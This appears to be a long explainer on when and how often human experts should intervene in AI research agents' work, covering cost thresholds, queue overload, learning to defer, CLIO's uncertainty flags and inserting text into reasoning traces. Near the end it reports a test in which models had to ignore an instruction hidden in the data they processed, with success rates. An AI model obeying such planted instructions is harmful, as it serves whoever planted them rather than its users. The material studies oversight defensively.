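# When Experts Should Step Into an AI's Reasoning: Timing, Frequency and Overload in Scientific Decisions

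## What the question is and the terms it needs

Scientists now delegate long stretches of research to AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out many steps, using tools such as code or laboratory instruments. Agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run analyses, and in some laboratories choose the next sample to measure. A human expert can step in before the work starts, at planned checkpoints, when the agent asks for help, or whenever something looks wrong. Each intervention takes time and attention, both of which are limited. Researchers therefore study when an intervention is worth the expert's time and attention, and how many interventions one person can handle.

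### Four places to correct a drug search

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers ran the search with Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Oncologists read its thirty top-ranked proposals and picked five drugs to test in the laboratory. Three reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in a dish.

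A decision point is a step where the work could go more than one way and the choice affects what follows. A search like this has at least four: the hypothesis, the experimental design, the data analysis and the final claim. Gottweis and colleagues don't report how much time or money a correction takes at any of them, so the comparison here is partly illustrative.

An expert who corrects hypotheses must take time to read them. The oncologists had to go through thirty proposals, and by choosing five they spared the laboratory from testing the other twenty-five. If each drug has to be tested three times on each of five cell lines, their choice saves 375 runs. They may also have rejected a drug that works, and nobody can tell without testing the twenty-five.

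An experiment's design is easy to correct before the experiment begins. The researchers used four leukaemia cell lines and a fifth line, TK6, that is not leukaemic. In one test, the compound KIRA6 inhibited the most sensitive leukaemia line by half at 10 nanomolar, but it took 180 nanomolar to do the same to TK6. That 18-fold gap is the reason to think KIRA6 might harm leukaemia cells at doses that spare other cells. If the plan had left out TK6, an expert could have added it in a few minutes before the experiment, but adding it afterwards would have meant more lab work.

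*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides a real example of an error in data analysis, from genetics. Its system tests hypotheses against large datasets on how cells respond when researchers disturb single genes. At one stage it grouped paralogs, genes descended from copies of one ancestral gene, by the first letters of their names. The resulting families made no biological sense. Separate audit agents exposed the mistake afterwards, and the scientist had to look past the reported significance values to judge what the analysis was worth. Correcting this kind of mistake is demanding for the expert because it is in the code and data. The correction adds little work for the laboratory, since the measurements are still sound and a computer can repeat the analysis, and it prevents later hypotheses from being based on false families.

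The last stage at which an expert can step in is the claim. Binimetinib, one of the three successful drugs in the leukaemia search, inhibited most of the leukaemia lines at very low doses. An earlier clinical trial had found that it did little on its own for heavily pretreated patients with one genetic form of the disease. An expert who knows the trial can narrow a claim about treating leukaemia to one about cells in a dish. This takes little time and protects anyone who would act on the claim, but it recovers none of the laboratory's work. An expert who sees only the finished paper also misses a lot. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evaluations of polished papers in which failures were visible only in the code and in traces of the work. A reasoning trace is the written record of the intermediate steps an AI produces on the way to an answer or action.

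An early correction saves more in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Catching a bad idea about a drug early can therefore save weeks of lab work.

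### Why nobody can watch every step

Experts have to choose among these moments because the volume of work in late 2026 makes it impractical to approve everything an agent does. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents wrote 936 research papers. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) adds that the agents belonged to 35 laboratories and kept a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Checking each number for ten seconds would take one person about 5,300 hours.

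Single agents also work for longer without help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours with no human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are a company's own figures about AI research, and they are weak evidence about chemistry or medicine. Agents also failed to finish more than half of the tasks in each group without human help, and TechRadar notes that work which looks complete can need substantial correction.

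The division of labour between humans and AI varies in drug discovery. *Robin* (2025) presents a system that proposes treatments for a named disease, analyses the laboratory data and updates its hypotheses. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a human still runs the wet-lab experiment in this loop, and the system then pools eight separate analyses of the results. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) presents a newer system that coordinates many scientific tools in early-stage drug discovery, but its link to robots for synthesis and testing is still only planned.

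In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chooses measurements in such a laboratory within limits people set beforehand. In a simulation that replayed old data, the agent measured the best reaction condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Asking a chemist to approve each injection would lose much of that gain. The paper also requires that an autonomous agent be able to identify when to defer to a human.

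### Where the question comes from

The question's present wording comes from *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization*, a Microsoft paper of August 2025. In it, Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell wrote that it is crucial to understand "when experts need to interject without oversaturation" and to ensure that critical decisions are steerable. Their system, CLIO, has a language model reflect on its own reasoning and track its uncertainty as it works.

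Oversaturation occurs when an expert receives more requests or material than they can judge carefully. A decision is steerable if an expert can understand it and change it in time to affect the result. For example, the choice of cell lines stops being steerable when the experiment starts, however well the expert understands it. A choice recorded on page 400 of a log may still be open to change, but hardly anyone will find it.

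The CLIO paper raises this question but mostly leaves it open. Its main test measured accuracy on 152 exam questions in biology and medicine, with no expert stepping in, and it left steering in the middle of a task to future work. Microsoft's accompanying post, *Self-adaptive reasoning for science*, addresses overload more directly, saying that systems of this kind tend to raise too many flags. Its remedy is to let scientists set the threshold of uncertainty that triggers a flag. Microsoft gives no value for this threshold, and the right one presumably differs between a literature search and a synthesis that uses up the last of a reagent.

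### Too little and too much

An expert can step in too little or too much. Stepping in too little lets a mistake pass into everything built on it. This can happen even when a person is present, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Agents that review other agents have a similar weakness. Times Higher Education reports that, in the study of 936 agents, evaluations based only on a manuscript's text missed errors in the experimental code.

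The other error is to step in too often. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents an automated research pipeline with several levels of human involvement, describes both errors. Full automation lowers quality where the work needs domain judgement, and requiring approval of every step cancels the efficiency expected from automation. The paper places the useful level of involvement between these extremes, at a few decision points with large consequences.

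Experts can do harm by giving bad advice as well as by taking up time. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of agents that develop algorithms for chip design, reports that a technical suggestion from the human researchers brought no improvement, and concludes that their advice was itself a hypothesis to investigate. An expert who corrects often will sometimes replace a good choice with a worse one.

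The two errors can also occur together. Someone who must approve a hundred steps may stop reading after the thirtieth but keep approving, so the last seventy steps look supervised when they were not.

### Timing, frequency, content and who starts

An intervention is any expert input during the work that approves, corrects or redirects it. "More human oversight" can mean that experts intervene earlier, intervene more often, bring more expertise or keep more of the initiative. Someone who wants to know whether oversight helps has to distinguish between these.

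The drug search suggests that experts should step in early, but some problems arise only later. Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, used a successor of CLIO to design a compound for a battery electrolyte. The agent first worked through three rounds unsupervised. In the second, a tool for planning chemical syntheses gave a route that started from the wrong molecular skeleton, and the agent did not notice. A chemist who read the route that day could have caught the error. Later, the chemists made the compound, measured it and found that its electrochemical reaction reversed poorly. None of the agent's prediction tools could have anticipated this, and nobody had a measurement to correct from until then. Using the new data, the agent and chemists arrived at a second compound whose reaction reversed better and which kept most of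 the first one's gain in voltage.

Frequency is a count of interventions, regardless of their content. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project in which people intervened rarely and only on strategy. They wrote the brief, fixed how the agent waited for its computing jobs, and pushed it towards structural ideas when progress levelled off. They never picked a hypothesis, wrote code or interpreted a result. Interventions can also have little to do with science. In the logic part of the chip-design project, four of the sixteen intervention episodes that the authors selected cut back reviews and procedures that had grown up around the research. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle scientific evidence, proposes a more technical role for experts, who would inspect which data the agent excluded and why, reproduce its key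 outputs, and separate association from mechanism in its claims. The benchmark did not measure whether these checks help.

Who starts the exchange matters because each arrangement relies on a different party to get it right. An interjection is an intervention the expert makes unasked while the AI is still reasoning or working, so it depends on the expert paying attention. A checkpoint is a point fixed in advance at which the AI stops and waits for the expert, so it depends on the workflow's designer having anticipated where problems would arise. A pause request is a stop the AI itself calls, usually because its estimated uncertainty is high. It fails when the AI is confident in something false or flags the wrong problem. In the battery project, the agent marked the faulty synthesis route "proceed with caution" because of possible contaminating side products, so a pause then would have sent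 the chemist to look at those. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that research on human feedback usually defines it as information people give after a system has acted, which doesn't fit any of the three arrangements well.

Comparisons between real systems tend to change several of these things at once. In AutoResearchClaw, one mode stops at three checkpoints and another brings the researcher in at six decision points, partly to develop hypotheses and draft the paper with the agent. If the second mode does better, the cause could be the number of stops, their position or the richer contribution. Two other modes are easier to compare because both have three stages for intervention, one set before the experiment and the other after it, so only the timing of the stops changes. The expert's task still differs, since choosing a hypothesis is a different job from judging a draft. Some experiments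 limit this problem with a scripted expert, which is expert input written beforehand and inserted at set stages instead of coming from a live person. Scripts let researchers control what the expert contributes, but they leave out fatigue, doubt and haste.

### A classification of feedback

*Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, sorts existing systems by how people can intervene in them. It takes three dimensions from a survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

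- Type: *evaluative* feedback assesses the output, for instance with a score or a ranking. *Guidance* gives instructions, demonstrations or critiques. *Corrective* feedback edits or fixes what the agent did.
- Granularity: *coarse* feedback is a single verdict on a whole output, and *fine* feedback concerns a particular step or part.
- Phase: the expert gives feedback *before* the task, *during* it or *after* it.

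Zou and colleagues describe the trade-offs of each option. Scores are easy to collect but give the agent little information about what to improve, while corrections give it much more but take more of the expert's effort. A coarse verdict doesn't identify the specific error. Feedback before the task can prevent serious mistakes, feedback during it needs timely notification, and feedback afterwards interrupts nobody but cannot change the finished task. The survey also includes a fourth type, implicit feedback, which the agent infers from what people do and which Emami and colleagues leave out.

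They then distinguish four channels through which feedback enters. The last column gives their label for each example.

| Channel | When the expert can act | Example | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished artifacts | When the agent hands over its paper or results | AI Scientist v2, which automates research from idea to manuscript | Evaluative, coarse, after |
| Phase boundaries | Between stages, such as hypothesis and experiment | Co-Scientist | Evaluative, coarse, during |
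| Research plans | Before the agent carries out its plan | Organa, a robotic assistant for chemistry | Guidance, fine, before |
| Steering or interruption | At any time | FreePhDLabor, which writes corrections into the agent's lasting memory | Corrective, fine, during |

Emami and colleagues find that most systems confine people to setting goals and checking results. Systems that take feedback on finished artifacts are the largest group, and only a handful let a scientist interrupt at will. The nineteen systems in their overview fit this pattern, with eleven taking mainly evaluative feedback and three taking mainly corrective feedback. These proportions are a rough guide, since Emami and colleagues chose the nineteen as representative examples. Each label also describes only a system's main feedback channel. Co-Scientist is labelled coarse and evaluative, yet Gottweis and colleagues describe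 scientists suggesting hypotheses to it and refining its ideas in conversation. Still, *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that most research improves the agents and little of it helps scientists inspect and steer what the agents produce.

Letting experts interrupt freely does not settle the matter either. Emami and colleagues point out that it works only if someone watches continuously or the agent knows when to ask, and in their small test an agent mostly did not know when to ask. But if experts can respond only to finished artifacts, three of the four corrections in the leukaemia search come too late to save any work. The expert could still narrow the claim about binimetinib, but would discover a missing comparison line only after the cells were dead.

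## Theory: when an interruption is worth its cost

An expert who can interrupt at any time still has to decide when to do it. One approach is to estimate how much work an intervention would save and how much it would add, and to step in when the saving is larger. The rule below applies this approach to a single decision point and measures both amounts in hours of project work.

### A rule for one decision point

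If the AI has made a mistake and the expert fixes it, the project avoids a loss. If the AI was right, the expert may replace a correct step with a wrong one. The expert's attention costs something in both cases. The rule therefore needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong at this step.
- *d* is the chance that the expert catches an error and fixes it in time.
- *L* is the loss that the fix avoids.
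- *f* is the chance that the expert spoils a correct step.
- *M* is the loss from spoiling it.
- *c* is the cost of the expert's attention.

The expected gain from intervening is

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

and the expert should intervene when this is above zero. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of error at which an intervention pays for itself:

p* = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7) and spoils 5% of correct steps (f = 0.05). A spoiled step wastes 10 hours (M), and each check takes half an hour of the expert's time (c). If an error would waste 40 hours, as a poor design choice early in a project might, the threshold for checking is an error probability of 1/28.5, or about 3.5%. If it would waste 4 hours, as at a late step that is easy to redo, the threshold is 1/3.3, or about 30%. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time at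 both steps, checking saves 1.85 hours on average at the early step but loses about 40 minutes at the late one.

When p is low, the expected loss from spoiling a correct step is about equal to the value of the expert's attention in this example. When an expert judges hypotheses, rejecting a good one may lose far more than ten hours. If M were also 40 hours, the threshold for the early step would rise from 3.5% to 8.3%. The oncologists in the leukaemia search took this risk when they set drugs aside.

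The rule works with averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 400 hours the same as a certain loss of four hours. That is reasonable when a team can make up the loss by working longer, but it is a poor guide when a step could injure someone or use up an irreplaceable sample.

### Early errors and late evidence

Early errors often take more work to fix because later work depends on them. Suppose a project has ten four-hour stages, each using the results of the one before, and nobody checks anything until the end. A mistake in the first stage means redoing all forty hours, while a mistake in the last means redoing four. Forty and four hours are the two values of L in the example.

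L is smaller if something else would reveal the mistake sooner. If an automatic test after the third stage would catch the first-stage mistake, the expert's correction saves only twelve hours, and the threshold rises from 3.5% to about 11%. An expert therefore has less reason to step in early when a field has quick automatic checks, as mathematics does in Zitnik's comparison.

Stepping in early doesn't help when the evidence that would reveal the error doesn't exist yet. In the battery project, an expert reviewing the first compound's design would have had a d close to zero for the flaw that appeared only in the measurements. Suppose d is 5% before the first measurement, when a correction can save 40 hours, and 90% after it, when a correction can save only 10. The early review is then worthwhile only if p is above 40%, but the later one is worthwhile if p is above about 10.5%. The early review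 looks better on L alone, but the product of d and L is 2 hours before the measurement and 9 hours after it, so the later review is better. A team in this position may gain more by bringing a measurement forward, perhaps with a small pilot experiment, than by asking an expert to examine the plan more closely.

L can also be largest at the end, for example when the last step of a synthesis uses up a scarce reagent or when a published claim misleads other people. The number of remaining stages is a poor predictor of either loss.

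### Mixed initiative and learning to defer

Horvitz (1999) set out a decision rule of this form for software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program can start an action. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and offered to show the calendar or schedule a meeting. After training on about 1,000 messages, it estimated from the email's text how likely the user was to want this help.

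Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action passes the point where acting and not acting have equal expected value. The rule above follows if the action is the expert's intervention and "the user wants it" is replaced with "the AI is wrong". Intervening then gains d·L − c if the AI is wrong and loses f·M + c if it is right. Setting the two expected values equal gives the threshold p*, which is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

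The values also depend on what the person is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, while failing to help does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers it. LookOut also adjusted when it offered help. Its users wanted more time with long messages before accepting help, so the program waited longer when the message was longer. An agent could likewise hold a request until there is a break in the scientist's own work, if it can do something else in the meantime.

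Horvitz's program had a third option, which was to ask the user a question before acting. A question is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it suits the middle range of probabilities. An agent's short question to an expert can serve the same purpose. For the late step with L = 4, suppose a short question takes 0.1 hours of the expert's attention, catches 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct steps. The agent should then continue alone if p is below about 12%, ask the question if p is between 12% and 50%, and stop for a full review above that. When a full review was the only way to interrupt, the threshold was 30%.

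Machine-learning researchers study a similar choice, called *learning to defer*. They train a system to decide which cases a model should answer and which a person should. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) names papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as foundations of this research. In the basic version, training penalises the system for the error of whichever party decided the case, so the system learns to hand over cases where the person is more likely to be right. This is the rule above with L equal to M and no cost of attention, so the system hands over a case when p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f.

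The basic version is usually trained on a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. That works for classifying images, but a scientific project rarely offers thousands of similar decisions with known outcomes. Handing over a case is also a narrow form of collaboration. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues argue in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making* that designers should go beyond deferral to systems in which people and machines can each use the other's insight. The rule for a single decision point is similarly narrow. It doesn't count the benefit of a correction to the agent's later steps, so it undervalues experts whose advice improves those steps.

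### One expert and a queue

An expert who supervises several agents, or one agent that asks often, has a queue of requests, so the time to answer each one depends on how many others are waiting. In the simplest model, one expert answers requests in the order they arrive and does nothing else. Requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the expert can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from sending a request to receiving the answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

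Suppose an expert takes ten minutes on average to review a request, and so can handle six an hour. The table shows what happens as more requests arrive.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the expert is busy | Average time to clear a request | Total time one extra request adds | Threshold if L = 40 | Threshold if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 3.7% | 32% |
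| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 6 hours | 5.6% | 48% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 67 hours | 27% | Never worthwhile |

The expert works at the same speed in every row. Delays grow because random arrivals bunch together, and a busy expert has little spare time to clear a backlog. The fourth column is larger than the third because it includes the delay an extra request causes for those behind it. It is the derivative, with respect to λ, of the average number of requests in the system, λ/(μ − λ), which is μ/(μ − λ)². At five requests an hour, an extra request takes an hour to clear and delays others by five hours in total.

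This delay raises c. The thresholds in the table still count the expert's attention as half an hour of project work, since ten minutes of a scarce expert's time can be worth more than ten minutes of project work. They also add six minutes of project work, also an illustrative figure, for each hour of delay in the fourth column. At 5.7 requests an hour, interrupting the expert about the late step is never worthwhile, even if the AI is certain to be wrong.

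A long queue also lowers d. If the agent continues while it waits, it may be too late to change the questioned decision when the expert reaches it. An expert who hurries to clear a backlog may also miss more, and later sections examine measurements of this in people. If d falls by half at five requests an hour, the thresholds rise from 5.6% to 11% for the early step and from 48% to 84% for the late one. The queue affects important requests too, because an expert who answers in order of arrival reaches a serious question only after the trivial ones ahead of it.

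The model's figures are long-run averages. If an expert started each morning with no requests waiting and received 5.7 an hour, delays would not reach the long-run average by evening. Delays are also shorter when reviews vary less in length. If every review took exactly ten minutes and five requests arrived an hour, each request would take 35 minutes on average from arrival to completion, instead of an hour.

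Saketos and colleagues model a system that decides whether to accept each of a language model's answers or add it to an expert's review queue. The best policy sends an answer to the expert when its expected cost of error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the future delay it will cause. This is the rule above for an expert who always fixes errors and never introduces them, with a c that grows with the queue. In their experiments, the cost was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If waiting had no cost, the system should send every answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. With the waiting cost included and an expert who had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, the highest cut-off under their formula is about 69%. The cut-off falls as the queue lengthens, so the system should accept more answers without review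 when the expert is busy.

Fatigue can reduce d even without a backlog. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that earlier methods assume an expert's accuracy never changes. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has already judged. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the expert warms up, and then declines towards 50%. After the warm-up, each case the system hands over therefore lowers the expert's accuracy on later cases. On four sets of images, FALCON generally got more cases right than earlier methods for the same amount of human work. However, the experts were simulated using the same kind of fatigue curve that FALCON was trained on. The result supports accounting for fatigue if it has roughly this shape, but gives no estimate of how quickly a scientist tires when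 reading an agent's work.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In research on human-robot interaction, *fan-out* is the number of robots one person can operate at once. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it going again. A simple estimate of fan-out is the sum of these two times divided by the interaction time. If an AI agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of an expert's time, one expert can supervise at most six such agents.

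The limit of six agents assumes that they take turns perfectly. If both times vary at random, as in the queue model, and the agents stop while they wait, each of the six waits about 14 minutes on average for the expert to be free. Doubling the number of agents to twelve raises the average wait to about an hour and increases the total work they complete by less than a quarter.

Agents that stop while they wait send no new requests, so they cannot overload the expert. If they keep working instead, they can, and their queue behaves more like the one in the table. A designer must therefore choose between idle agents and a growing backlog of decisions that the agents may already have built on.

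Scientific work probably lowers the ceiling on how many agents one expert can supervise. An expert who returns to an analysis after working on five others has to remember its purpose and what the agent has tried. If this takes ten more minutes each time, the ceiling falls from six agents to three and a half. Neglect time is also harder to judge. Anyone can see that a robot has stopped moving, but an agent that has misread a dataset may keep producing plausible tables for hours.

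### Which questions to give the expert

A team can save capacity by asking the expert about only part of a decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in the review of scientific papers. It divides a review into ten aspects, such as novelty and the rigour of the evidence. A language model assesses all ten, and a selection rule chooses the few to ask a human about.

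In the simplest version of the model, the value of asking about an aspect is β²·V. V is how much the human's judgement varies beyond what the AI's assessments predict, and β is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final score. Suppose β is 2 and V is 0.03 for novelty, while β is 0.5 and V is 0.1 for clarity. The AI predicts the human's judgement less well on clarity, but asking about novelty is worth almost five times as much (0.12 against 0.025). Sending an expert every point on which the AI is unreliable is therefore a mistake, since some of those points hardly affect the final score.

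Tan and colleagues tested this by predicting the average review scores of about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. A statistical model that used only the AI's assessments was off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding one well-chosen human judgement reduced the error to below 0.55. With the two GPT models they tried, most selection rules needed human judgements on only two or three aspects to match a prediction based on all ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose assessments were less accurate, they needed four or five. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most worked less well than choosing by expected value.

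This test probably overstates how well the method works, because nobody asked the reviewers any questions. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the human judgements from finished reviews, then used them to predict the same reviewers' scores. A reviewer who answers only two questions might not read the paper as closely as one who writes a full review. The saving in human time could therefore be much smaller than the saving in the number of judgements.

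In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, rules that asked about the same aspects of every paper did better than a rule that chose the aspects from the AI's assessment of each paper. They attribute this to the limited data, which made the tailored rule's estimates unreliable. A laboratory with records of a few dozen projects has far less data than they had, so it may do better with a few fixed checkpoints than with a trained system that chooses when to interrupt.

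All these calculations assume that people can agree on what counts as an error. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that how involved a person should be depends on how well defined the task is. They call a system human-in-the-loop when the AI makes the decisions and a person corrects it, and AI-in-the-loop when the person makes the decisions with the AI's support. Human-in-the-loop systems suit well-defined tasks, such as identifying drug interactions, while AI-in-the-loop systems suit less well-defined ones, such as general medical diagnosis.

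Natarajan and colleagues wrote a position paper without experiments, and its categories depend on where one draws a task's boundaries. It lists the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a task to automate but puts general diagnosis in the other category. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds are nested, with well-defined tasks inside poorly defined ones. A drug search contains both. Fitting a curve to measurements of cell survival has a standard of correctness, so a team can estimate p and decide how often to check. Choosing which disease the laboratory should spend a year on has no such standard, so there is no error rate to compare with a threshold, and the expert should make that decision from the start.

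### When the AI is confident and wrong

Even for a well-defined task, somebody has to estimate p. The easiest source is the AI's own confidence, but this has the same weakness as pause requests. When the AI is confidently wrong, the estimate of p is low, so under the rule the expert should not intervene, even though the step needs it.

Experiments by Saketos and colleagues show how large this problem can be. A model generated twenty answers to each question, and its confidence score was the share that agreed with the chosen answer. This score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. On MedMCQA, when all twenty answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly changed with the score. These were small models from the Qwen family answering isolated questions, so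 the percentages don't carry over to a large research agent.

They do show how a misleading score would affect decisions under the rule. Someone who took full agreement as certainty would set p at zero and never intervene, even though the larger model's true p was 21%. With the numbers from the earlier example, intervening at the early step would have gained about five hours on average. Intervening at the late step would have lost about 20 minutes, so not intervening there would have been right despite the mistaken p. Misplaced confidence therefore does the most harm at decisions where a missed error has the worst consequences.

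These decisions also least need a precise estimate of the agent's error rate. If the threshold is 3.5%, a team only needs to know that the agent is wrong more often than about one time in thirty. It can then put a checkpoint at every such step, regardless of the agent's confidence. At a threshold of 30%, precision matters more, because a poor estimate will waste the expert's time or let errors through.

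A system can learn the true error rates from the expert's answers, but only for the steps it sends, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. Saketos and colleagues found that a method relying on the average accuracy observed so far could overestimate the model's accuracy at a confidence level, stop sending those answers, and so never collect the data to correct its estimate. Their own method starts by assuming that the model is always wrong at every confidence level, and relaxes this assumption as the expert's answers come in. On the medical questions, a method that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best version.

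A research team can do something similar by having an expert check a random sample of the agent's confident steps. These checks can be worthwhile even when the single-step rule would rule them out, because that rule leaves out what the team learns about p. Suppose that 21% of confident steps are wrong and the expert catches 70% of errors. Ten random checks would then reveal at least one error about 80% of the time. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. That assumption is safer for exam questions than for research, where the chip designers found that their own advice needed testing. If the expert misses some errors, the team would tend to underestimate p even after many checks, because it would record each missed error as a correct step.

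## Tests on models alone: how corrections change the reasoning

The rule for a single decision point assumes that once an expert corrects an error, the AI carries on from the corrected step. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption without experts, by inserting text into a model's reasoning and observing how the rest changes. They can repeat such a test thousands of times, varying the text and its position, which would be very hard with working scientists.

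### How CLIO works

CLIO, the Microsoft system whose designers asked when experts should interject, is a program that calls a language model many times. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3, learns during training to work through a problem before it answers, and its users have little control over how it does so. CLIO instead organises the reasoning while it works on a question, using a model without this training. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

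1. CLIO turns the question into a starting state and has the model propose several next steps.
2. It rates its confidence in each resulting state. If the state solves the problem, or confidence reaches a set threshold, that line of reasoning ends.
3. If confidence is too low, CLIO calls itself on that state. The new call starts with a clean context, free of half-finished thoughts from other lines, and CLIO can give it a different focus or problem-solving approach. It mostly uses this option to resolve an uncertainty it has found.
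4. At a maximum depth, CLIO makes a limited number of last attempts and stops.
5. The model combines the surviving states into an answer.

For example, with three proposals per state and a maximum depth of two, this procedure can generate up to 39 intermediate states for one question. The depth limit reduces computation and improves accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that without it, the system kept prompting itself to explore further and arrived at wrong results. To avoid stopping too early, CLIO makes the command that ends a line of reasoning available only after it has explored that line enough.

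CLIO can also run the procedure several times and pool the results in a graph. A model extracts the things mentioned in each run and the relationships between them, for example that a drug blocks a particular protein. CLIO then groups related items into clusters, summarises each cluster, and searches the graph to answer the question. Cheng and colleagues chose this over asking a model to pick the best answer, because one forceful but mistaken argument can dominate the model's choice.

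The scientist can see how uncertain CLIO is, where it has raised a flag and how the graph supports its conclusion. According to Microsoft, the scientist corrects CLIO by criticising a step or editing a belief, then running it again from that point. Cheng and colleagues mention runs of more than ten hours with scientific tools. If someone edits a belief from the first hour of such a run, CLIO may have to repeat nine hours of work.

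### What the CLIO tests measured

Cheng and colleagues tested CLIO on the 152 text-only biology and medicine questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. None of the systems could use tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 13 questions correctly (8.55%) on its own and 34 (22.37%) with CLIO. The reasoning model o3 answered 21 correctly at its high-effort setting and 17 at its low one. CLIO's results by subject add up to 35 rather than 34, which doesn't affect the comparison.

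In Microsoft's breakdown of the gain, repeated calls within a single run added 5.92 percentage points, or nine questions. That brought GPT-4.1 to 22 correct answers, one more than o3. Pooling several runs added the other twelve correct answers. CLIO's clear lead over o3 thus depended on using more computing on each question, and pooling might have helped o3 too.

The score is now mainly of historical interest. Cheng and colleagues expected new models to saturate the exam, and later models have scored well above 22% on it as a whole. In 2025, CLIO got 118 of the 152 questions wrong, so a scientist using it would have needed a way to tell which answers to doubt.

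Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of error in CLIO's uncertainty. In their immunology examples, uncertainty fell during runs that ended in a correct answer and rose during runs that ended in a wrong one. In some wrong runs, it swung up and down as CLIO tried and failed to resolve a doubt, but CLIO still gave an answer. In another pattern, uncertainty rose slowly during a wrong run but stayed low throughout. A flag triggered by high uncertainty would miss that run, which is again the problem of confident errors. A flag triggered by rising uncertainty might catch it.

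Cheng and colleagues' statistical comparisons make the signal look less dependable. In one, correct runs started with slightly higher uncertainty than wrong ones (an effect size of 0.17), so a flag based on the initial level would have directed the scientist to correct runs slightly more often. Correct runs also had a wider range of uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large swings indicate a wrong answer. The clearest results came from neuroscience, where correct runs resolved more of their uncertainties and showed a falling trend, with effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.61. Cheng and colleagues warn that mixing multiple-choice and open questions may have skewed the comparisons.

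Cheng and colleagues also measured uncertainty after the runs had ended, using prompts to extract it from the reasoning. A system that flagged a problem halfway through a run would have only half the uncertainty curve. They conclude that swings in uncertainty are clear signals to bring in the user, but no expert took part, so the tests don't show when an expert should interject.

### Inserting text into a trace

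*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (March 2025) describes a more direct way to steer a reasoning model, by adding text to its trace. The model writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model continues from an added sentence much as if it had written the sentence itself.

The method needs no retraining. A small program checks the latest words of the trace for a trigger and adds a prepared sentence when it finds one. The trigger can be the start of the reasoning, its end, or a word such as "wait" in the middle. If the request is for a travel plan without commas, for example, the program adds a first-person reminder to avoid them.

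On about 500 prompts with checkable instructions of this kind, the insertion raised the share of fully compliant answers by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, models had to ignore an unrelated instruction hidden in the data they were processing. One model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did so in 35% of cases without the insertion and 50% with it. A reminder in the user's prompt alone raised the figure to 46%, and the reminder and insertion together raised it to 66%. The paper's explanation is that the model draws more on its own trace than on the prompt while reasoning. An expert's comment may therefore have more effect inside the trace than in an ordinary message.

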